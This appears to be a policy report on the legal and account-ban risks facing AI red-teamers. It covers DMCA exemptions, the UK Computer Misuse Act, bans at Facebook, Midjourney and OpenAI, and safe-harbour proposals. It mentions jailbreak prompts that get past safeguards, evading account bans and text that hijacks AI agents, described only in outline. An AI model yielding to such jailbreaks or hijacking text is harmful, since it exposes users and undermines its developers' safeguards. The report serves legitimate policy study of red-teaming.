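Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* recounts that security researchers won an exemption in 2015. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research into bias in generative AI models. He was supported by HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security testers, the advocacy group Hacking Policy Council, and a number of academics.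 These supporters asked the Office to widen the exemption to all research on AI "trustworthiness", including discrimination, infringement and sexual images.

Film, software and news industry groups objected to the exemption, some because they feared piracy and more cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024). The bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that it would cover disc players and televisions with AI features. Opponents' more damaging argument was that the supporters hadn't identified which locks they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to override.

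The Register largely agreed. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she recommended refusing the exemption because the companies' control over access, rather than section 1201, was what stopped the researchers. The companies ran the models on their own systems, so they could close an account even if copyright law allowed the research. Supporters had cited research on models whose developers let anyone download them, but had given no example of section 1201 hindering it. According to one of their sources, testers preferred such models because no company could cut off their access.

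She also doubted that ordinary testing involved circumvention. Circumvention depends on whether a measure controls access to a copyrighted work, and it was unclear what work a tester reaches by getting past a safeguard. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is copyrightable. Even if it is, a user who types into a website may never access the model itself, since other programs can sit between them.

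The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists three practices that the Copyright Office said the DMCA's ban does not cover: using prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a suspension, and exceeding limits on how fast a user can send requests. Breaking encryption to study a model for purposes other than security probably remains illegal. Suzanne Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the refusal to grant an exemption was not a judgment on the research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

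For most testers, the Copyright Office's reasoning that their practices aren't circumvention is more useful than an exemption would have been, because exemptions last only three years and come with conditions. But judges don't have to follow the Office's reading. They could also decide that a particular product works differently, for instance if its safeguard does keep users out of a copyrighted program.

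OpenAI has benefited from a narrow reading of section 1201. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring a file on the publisher's websites that tells automated programs which pages not to copy. The judge who had handled the Times's suit dismissed that claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025), because such a file is only a request to stay away and does not control access. A term of service against testing a model works in much the same way. A safeguard is more likely to count as an access control, since it blocks some answers.

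The security research exemption gives little protection to someone testing a hosted chatbot. It applies to software on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a system whose owner or operator has authorised the work. Supporters of the AI exemption proposed the same condition. The Register pointed out that this would make the exemption pointless for hosted services, because a tester with the company's permission doesn't need one.

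The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets the timetable for the exemption round now under way. Supporters of new exemptions must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Replies are due on March 22, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Security researchers, including Blaze and Bellovin, petitioned to renew their exemption, and the Register intends to recommend renewal.

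The Copyright Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and grouped them into ten classes, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. His incomplete list of the classes includes subjects such as captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but not AI testing. He also quotes the Office confirming that an existing exemption lets researchers at nonprofit institutions break digital locks to compile training data for AI models.

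In 2024 the Register invited AI researchers to petition again if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them. That will be hard, because she has already concluded that it doesn't apply to most of what they do. A petition would have a better chance if it concerned encrypted models inside cars, phones or toys that the researchers had bought, because the encryption actually blocks access to the model and the company can't cut researchers off by closing an account. The Register also suggested that Congress might want to act. Congress, unlike the Copyright Office, could also protect testers from contract claims.

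### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence for this basic offence is two years in prison. Companies can't sue under the Act, so a company seeking compensation from a tester would have to rely on contract or another civil claim.

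British courts have made a distinction similar to the one in *Van Buren*. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), the High Court held that two police officers who checked car registrations on the police computer for private reasons had not committed the basic offence, because they were entitled to use the system. Two years later, the House of Lords considered an American Express employee who could open the accounts assigned to her but had looked at others and passed on their details. It held that permission to see some accounts did not extend to the rest. The same reasoning would apply to a tester who opened other customers' conversations.

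Forbidden prompts are harder to classify. Under the Act, access is unauthorised if the person has no consent to "access of the kind in question" from someone entitled to control it. An AI company could argue that it consents to ordinary questions but not to those its terms prohibit. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), which concerned a related offence, a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails, and the High Court held that the company's consent to receive email did not cover messages meant to disrupt its system. A tester could reply that she was using the service as intended, by asking questions, and did not mean to disrupt it. No British court is known to have ruled on the point.

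The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for good intentions. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated to an appeal for victims of the 2004 tsunami, suspected the website was fake, and checked its security without permission. A court convicted him in 2005 and fined him £400. British prosecutors can drop a case that isn't in the public interest, but unlike American federal prosecutors, they have no instruction to decline charges over good-faith security research.

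Security companies have campaigned for years for a defence in the Act, and the government began reviewing the law in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. Researchers could rely on that defence in court, which they cannot do with the US Justice Department's policy. But a defence limited to vulnerabilities would still leave out researchers who study other problems. A tester in London who returned under a new name after a ban and documented a chatbot's racist answers might have found nothing that the law would recognise as a vulnerability.

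## Account bans and safe harbours for AI evaluators

A company can close a researcher's account without proving hacking, breach of contract or anything else in court. Facebook ended a study of political advertising this way in 2021, and AI companies and their testers now make many of the same arguments.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and Damon McCoy, an associate professor there, studied political advertising on Facebook. They helped create Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political ads Facebook showed them. The data went onto a public website, the Ad Observatory, which reporters used for election stories.

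Two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook sent the pair a cease-and-desist letter. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook Effort to Squelch Research on Disinformation*, Facebook threatened further action if they did not stop using the extension by November 30. Facebook also wanted them to delete everything they had collected, according to an open letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2020).

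The researchers carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook closed their accounts, cutting them off from its ad archive and from CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists had depended on the team's data, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook’s Effort to Squelch Independent Research*. The Virality Project, which America First Legal later attacked in *Hines v. Stamos*, was one of the partners affected.

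Facebook's justification was privacy. Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, wrote for the company that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and profile links, including data about people who had never installed it. He said Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched the tool and had offered them a fuller set of targeting data from the 2020 election on a protected platform, which they declined. Facebook had reason to worry about academics collecting user data, because a few years earlier one had gathered information on tens of millions of users through a quiz app and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

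Edelson and McCoy replied that the "users" Facebook was protecting were advertisers, who had agreed to make their ads public. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* supported their position. Edelson also pointed out that the ban came hours after she had told Facebook that the team was studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The study may explain the timing of the ban, but it doesn't explain the dispute, because Facebook had sent its letter more than two months before the attack.

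Clark had also linked the ban to Facebook's privacy settlement with the FTC. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021), then acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research". He noted that Facebook had since admitted its suggestion of a link was inaccurate, and said he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext.

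I think Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* makes the fairest criticism of both sides' certainty. It argues that the extension did add to Facebook's legal risk, but so did every business with access to Facebook data and every commercial scraper, and Facebook chose to act against the extension.

The FTC's letter left the ban in place, since Levine wrote that it wasn't the agency's role to settle individual disputes between Facebook and others. The researchers called for reinstatement based on the letter, but they had no legal order to enforce.

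### Bans and warnings for people who test AI models

AI testers depend on their accounts even more than Edelson did. Volunteers could show her the ads they saw, but a chatbot's answers normally appear only to the person who asked for them.

Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney retaliated the same day, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published the findings with him. It then suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Midjourney also added a threat to its terms of service against users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." This wording could frighten someone who makes copies to prove that the system produces them, though a company may fairly warn off people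 who sell copied images.

The artist Tim Boucher says he accidentally found a way around Midjourney's rules while trying to generate pictures of a "dystopian resort". The Daily Dot reports that Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about the exploit appeared.

In September 2024 OpenAI warned users who had asked its new o1-preview model how it reasoned. In emails, it accused them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and said they could lose access after further violations, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*. Some users believed that just typing "reasoning trace" had triggered the warning. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning partly for safety, because it wanted to monitor that reasoning without first having to filter it for the public. It also acknowledged a commercial reason, since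 competitors could learn from the text.

Automated enforcement can also affect people who aren't testing the model. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as @log4j for "cyber abuse", with about $500 of credit in it. He had been using OpenAI's tools to analyse the software in his own Samsung television. Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account, apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). Before the account was restored, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon had said that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary was hard to draw. The case had attracted a lot of attention online by then, and an unknown tester with the same complaint might have waited longer.

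Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans between July and December 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3% of the number of appeals. These figures cover all users, so they don't show how researchers fare. The low rate could mean that most bans were correct or that reviewers rarely change their minds.

### How legal threats change research

No survey of AI testers is known, but *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 112 people who investigate or report on cybersecurity, a neighbouring field. Of these, 90 were researchers and 22 were journalists. Overall, 69% said that they or their employer had faced threats of legal action. Among those, 69% had received a formal demand or lawyer's letter and 17% a subpoena or demand for information, but only 8% reported a lawsuit.

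After a legal threat, 63% neither retracted nor changed their work. The others included people whose employers didn't want a fight and people who had no lawyer to tell them how serious the threat was. Even so, 49 respondents (44%) said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting. Those threats include ones from criminals, who had threatened 39 respondents.

The respondents volunteered after seeing the survey online, and people with experiences to report were probably more likely to answer. So the percentages can't be applied to all security researchers, let alone to AI testers, who may worry more about losing an account than about being sued.

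The evidence on AI testers themselves is informal. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor et al. (2024) drew on their own experience and conversations with colleagues. Some testers chose milder subjects than the ones they thought important, for instance testing text when images might be more dangerous. Others shared their findings only with friends, so the public and other researchers learned of them late or not at all. These accounts have the opposite bias from the survey, because they leave out anyone who gave up the research.

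### Two promises

Longpre and 22 colleagues, including Southen, proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where safe harbours set out what outside hackers may do without being sued.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim under section 1201 of copyright law, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

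The technical safe harbour deals with account bans, which a promise not to sue does not prevent. Under it, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, explain and review suspensions, and reinstate researchers it had banned by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research just because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to stay within the systems the company had opened to testing, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly. They would normally keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across another person's data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies. Within those limits, both promises would cover every kind of output that the company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation.

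A safe harbour's protection depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that the company should not decide alone, and that researchers' conduct should be judged afterwards, in court if necessary. For account access, they suggest letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers. Each partner organisation would get its own access keys, so that a company could trace misuse to the partner responsible. A company that didn't want to delegate vetting could instead set up an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

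They also reviewed seven companies' policies in early 2024. The leading companies' terms banned most tests that matter for safety, and the existing safe harbours mainly covered security problems such as breaking into accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The group withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check those cases. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the group still found its scope unclear.

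In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept far more than security bugs, and a shared centre to pass on reports. The centre matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too, and a tester may not know whom to tell.

### What OpenAI will accept

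In March 2026, OpenAI began paying outsiders for reports of safety problems that aren't security flaws, though the programme covers less than its name suggests (OpenAI, 2026).

| What a tester finds | How OpenAI treats it |
|---|---|
| Access to data or features beyond her permissions | Security programme |
| Text that hijacks another user's AI agent at least half the time | Safety programme |
| A way to evade an account ban | Safety programme |
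| Answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning | Safety programme |
| A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, that produces rude language | Excluded |
| A jailbreak that produces dangerous biological information | Excluded, except in occasional private programmes that researchers can apply to join |
| Other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix | Case by case |

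In 2024, users of o1-preview received warnings for pursuing the kind of discovery that OpenAI may now pay for. Evading a ban is the conduct most likely to expose a tester to a hacking claim, so she would need to be sure the rules authorise her test before she runs it.

A test excluded from the rewards isn't necessarily forbidden. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention lawsuits or account protection, so a tester whose subject is excluded can't safely assume that she is protected from a lawsuit or an account ban. The programme pays up to $7,500, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says the rules follow those of the security programme, with some additions. OpenAI also leaves jailbreaks and other model behaviour out of its policy on cataloguing security flaws, and directs people to separate channels for reporting them.

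The security programme also restricted publication when it opened in 2023. Researchers had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised its release, which the company aimed to do within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Culafi of TechTarget that the rule was "shortsighted", because the public should know about risks that a company chooses not to fix. A delay is reasonable while the company repairs a flaw that criminals could use, but it is much harder to justify for a finding that a chatbot favours some job applicants over others, since publishing that helps no attacker.

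### Shared standards and the EU code

HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Its legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the new safe harbour builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's existing safe harbour for security research. With a common text, testers don't have to interpret a different promise for every company, but it protects them only at companies that adopt it.

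Good faith is also hard to define. When a company and a researcher disagree about it, HackerOne's older *Safe Harbor* refers them to common best practices in security research. AI testing has fewer settled practices, and Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed even about whether to warn a company before publishing.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the two promises. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most powerful models give independent evaluators free access and publish the criteria for choosing them. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for the evaluators' tests or published findings, which covers lawsuits and bans. Evaluators must meet conditions similar to those Longpre and colleagues proposed.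 A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days.

This table sets the 2024 review beside the companies' decisions on that chapter. The review didn't cover xAI.

| Company | Promise not to sue, early 2024 | Appeals process, early 2024 | Signed the EU safety chapter in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | None found, though it was handling appeals by 2025 | Yes |
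| Google | None found | None found | Yes |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | None found | No |
| xAI | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Yes |

The promise in the code protects evaluators to whom a company has given access. Someone who opens an ordinary account and starts testing would have trouble relying on it.

### Protection in statutes

Europe has gone further for social media. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. The regulator decides whether they qualify, so the platform can't choose only friendly academics. The platform can ask for changes to a request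 if it lacks the data, or if access would endanger its security or trade secrets.

Another part of Article 40 requires platforms to give qualifying researchers, including some at nonprofits, access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do this. These rules would have made Edelson's position against Facebook much stronger. They help AI testers less, because they concern risks from large platforms and search engines and don't give researchers a right to try to break a model's safeguards.

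A decree of December 2025 changed Portugal's cybercrime law so that security researchers who access a system to find a vulnerability are not punished if they meet strict conditions. They must report the flaw promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority, do no more than is necessary, and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. Like the defence under discussion in Britain, the exemption covers only vulnerabilities, and it doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

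Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the US Congress already encourages companies to protect security research and should do the same for AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* likewise called a safe harbour a top priority for policymakers.

### Objections

Criminals could claim to be researchers to gain a safe harbour's protection. Cambridge Analytica got its data through an academic, and in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour protects people based on their conduct, whatever they call themselves, and that anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules would lose that protection.

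That is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence months later, but a weaker one for bans. A company has to decide quickly whether to cut off someone who is asking about pathogens, because finding out later would be too late if the person was making one. Vetting researchers in advance would help with the most dangerous subjects, though it would slow researchers down and exclude some independent testers. For tests of bias or political slant, where misjudging a tester does little harm, companies could give a warning and a chance to explain before suspending an account.

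Vetting leads to the opposite worry, that companies will choose their own examiners. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* criticised companies in 2024 for giving legal permission to test only to a relatively small group they had picked. Members of Longpre's group had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped researchers get into its access programmes. Companies can't give everybody an unreleased model, and they have secrets to protect. But even a government tester can depend on their goodwill. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described reports that the two companies would not let Britain's AI Security Institute test new models. Independent vetting would reduce the problem only if companies couldn't pick which universities and nonprofits did the vetting.

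A promise also binds only the company that makes it. Many AI products combine one company's model with another's website, data or tools, and OpenAI requires people who test such connections to respect the other companies' terms. A tester who attacks a shopping assistant could have permission from the model's developer but not from the shop. Companies can withdraw their promises, but a company that had publicly authorised a kind of testing would struggle to call it hacking if it was done before the withdrawal.

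A statute could solve much of this by barring such lawsuits. Account bans would be harder to prevent by statute, because lawmakers would have to define when a company must keep serving a customer it wants to remove. The Digital Services Act handles a similar problem with platform data by giving the decision to a regulator. No country is known to have done the same for accounts with AI companies.
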